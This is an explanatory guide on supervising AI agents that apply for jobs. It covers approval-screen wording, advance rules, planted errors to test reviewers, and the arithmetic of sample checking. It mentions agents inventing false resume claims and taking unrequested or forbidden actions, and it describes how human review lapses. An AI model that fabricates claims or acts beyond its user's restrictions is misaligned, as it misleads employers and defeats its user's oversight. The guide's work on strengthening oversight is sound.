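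Most of them had done some checking. In 23 of the 71 cases, though, the checks were too general to target the likely faults. Examples include rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. People who noticed a fault spent almost 11 minutes on the task, compared with about 6 for those who missed it. The clerk could make the same mistake by rereading a resume for style and asking the agent whether everything in it is accurate.

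Catching an error seems to make people careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the latter case, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Rushing has a similar effect. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier set of interviews. Someone who has just lost a job will probably be rushing for weeks. The agent can help by preparing applications at least a day before the deadline, so the clerk doesn't have to read them at 11:30 at night.

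### Approval screens that help

The text on the approval screen greatly affects how often people approve requests that break a user's restrictions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of this text on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. The table gives the share of these that people approved.

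| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

The improvement from the third version to the fourth could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large. People also became slightly less willing to approve legitimate requests, from 91.7% with the first version to 85.8% with the last.

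A screen that reads "Submit to Northfield Foods?" is like the first version. A better one would quote the clerk's instruction to add no new skills, then state that the resume lists two years of Workday experience but the record lists none. It could also state that the employer's site doesn't allow withdrawals, since *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

A screen that makes review faster doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display.

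Setting rules in advance can spare users most of the approval screens, but it may let more unwanted actions through. Yan compared the two approaches with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

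Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already made the main decisions. The clerk should use "never" for anything they would always refuse, such as sending a passport scan or ticking an optional consent box, and save "ask" for decisions that depend on the job.

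*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Software can track whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it. A resume tool could add a false certificate to one draft in ten and suggest a break if the reviewer approves it. The tool must remove the certificate before anything goes out.

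One recommendation is that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the work. Applicants who review their own resumes can't meet this condition, but a former colleague who reads the resume once could catch claims the applicant would prefer to believe.

### Checking a sample and letting the rest go

If careful reading is hard to keep up, the clerk might do better to read a few applications properly and send the rest unread. Factories check products this way, and some programmers already supervise agents the same way. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review.

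Sampling works well for exposing a bad agent. If half of its applications contain a fault, as half of the drafts in Takano's guardrail test did, reading five gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one. It is much less useful when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of applications are faulty, independently of each other. The chance that *n* applications are all sound is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one fault is

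1 − 0.95^*n*.

Reading 10 applications gives a 40% chance. Reaching 95% requires reading 59, so someone who plans to send 60 could skip only one.

The clerk can read fewer applications if exactly three in a finished batch of 60 are faulty, because each sound one the clerk reads makes the unread ones more likely to be faulty. Reading 38 is then enough. At four minutes each, leaving the other 22 unread saves about an hour and a half, but on average they will include about one of the three faulty applications.

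These figures hold only if the clerk recognizes every fault. If the clerk notices only 60% of them, he or she has to read 99 items from a steady stream instead of 59.

A service that sends 10,000 applications a week is in a much better position, because its staff can read 59 in about four hours and, if they find a fault, hold the batch and repair the cause for everyone. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%, but that could still mean nearly 500 faulty applications a week. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need to read 299 without finding a fault, which takes about 20 hours.

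The service has to choose the sample at random and read it before sending the batch. Its staff can compare an application with the user's record, but they can't tell whether the record is true. They will also miss most faults that affect only one person. If 500 users each send 20 applications and one user's work permit answer is wrong, a sample of 59 has only an 11% chance of including any of that user's applications. The service can use sampling to check whether its software works, but each user still has to check their own facts.

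### When an application can go out unread

Unreviewed submission is easiest to defend when the agent has almost nothing left to decide. Five conditions would achieve this:

- The resume is one the applicant has already read, with no changes at all.
- The form is a standard one that the applicant has filled in before, and every answer comes from a current entry in the record.
- Nothing on the form asks for free text, so the agent has no reasons or motives to invent.
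- The applicant has chosen the employer by name. This keeps out fake advertisements and the applicant's present employer, and it means the applicant would really consider the job.
- The number is low, perhaps five a day, so that a mistake reaches few employers before anyone notices it.

Software can check all five conditions before each submission and hold the application if any of them fails. The second will fail often, because employers change their forms. The applicant also has to read the application if the form asks them to declare that they have read it. The agent should stay off sites that prohibit agents.

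The conditions are strict and rule out rewriting the application for each job, which is the main source of false claims. The agent is still useful for copying the same true answers into the same form, which it may do more accurately than a tired person.

### A student and a finance manager

Suppose a student wants evening shifts at a supermarket. Three chains have a total of 30 branches within reach, and each chain uses one form for all its branches. The student spends about half an hour filling in the first form for each chain by hand, and the agent copies the answers for the other branches. Reading all 30 applications at four minutes each would take two hours, and some shifts might be gone by then.

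The riskiest answer is the student's availability. "Free after 4 p.m. on weekdays" may stop being true when the timetable changes in January, so that entry should expire at the end of term. If a chain asks why the applicant wants to work at this branch, the agent should hold the form, because a stored answer such as "it's ten minutes from my college" would be true of only some branches. The agent should also stop as soon as the student accepts a job.

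A finance manager who wants to become a finance director might apply for eight jobs in three months. The number is low, but the other conditions aren't met, because each application needs its own resume and letter, and the manager may not know who the employer is until a recruiter names it. Carefully reviewing each application for half an hour would take four hours in total, so skipping review would save little time.

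The agent is still useful for the search. Suitable openings are rare, so the manager can set a low cut-off for matches and read everything the agent finds. The agent can also draft the resume from the record, but the manager should check every verb. "Led the merger of two finance teams" claims more responsibility than "supported the merger of two finance teams", and a board member may know someone who was there and can say which is accurate.

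A breach of confidentiality is a greater risk for the manager than for the student. The manager's list of excluded companies should include their present employer, its parent company and its auditors. When a recruiter advertises for an unnamed client, the agent should send nothing, not even a question. The manager can telephone first to ask who the client is, so that their resume doesn't reach their own chief executive.
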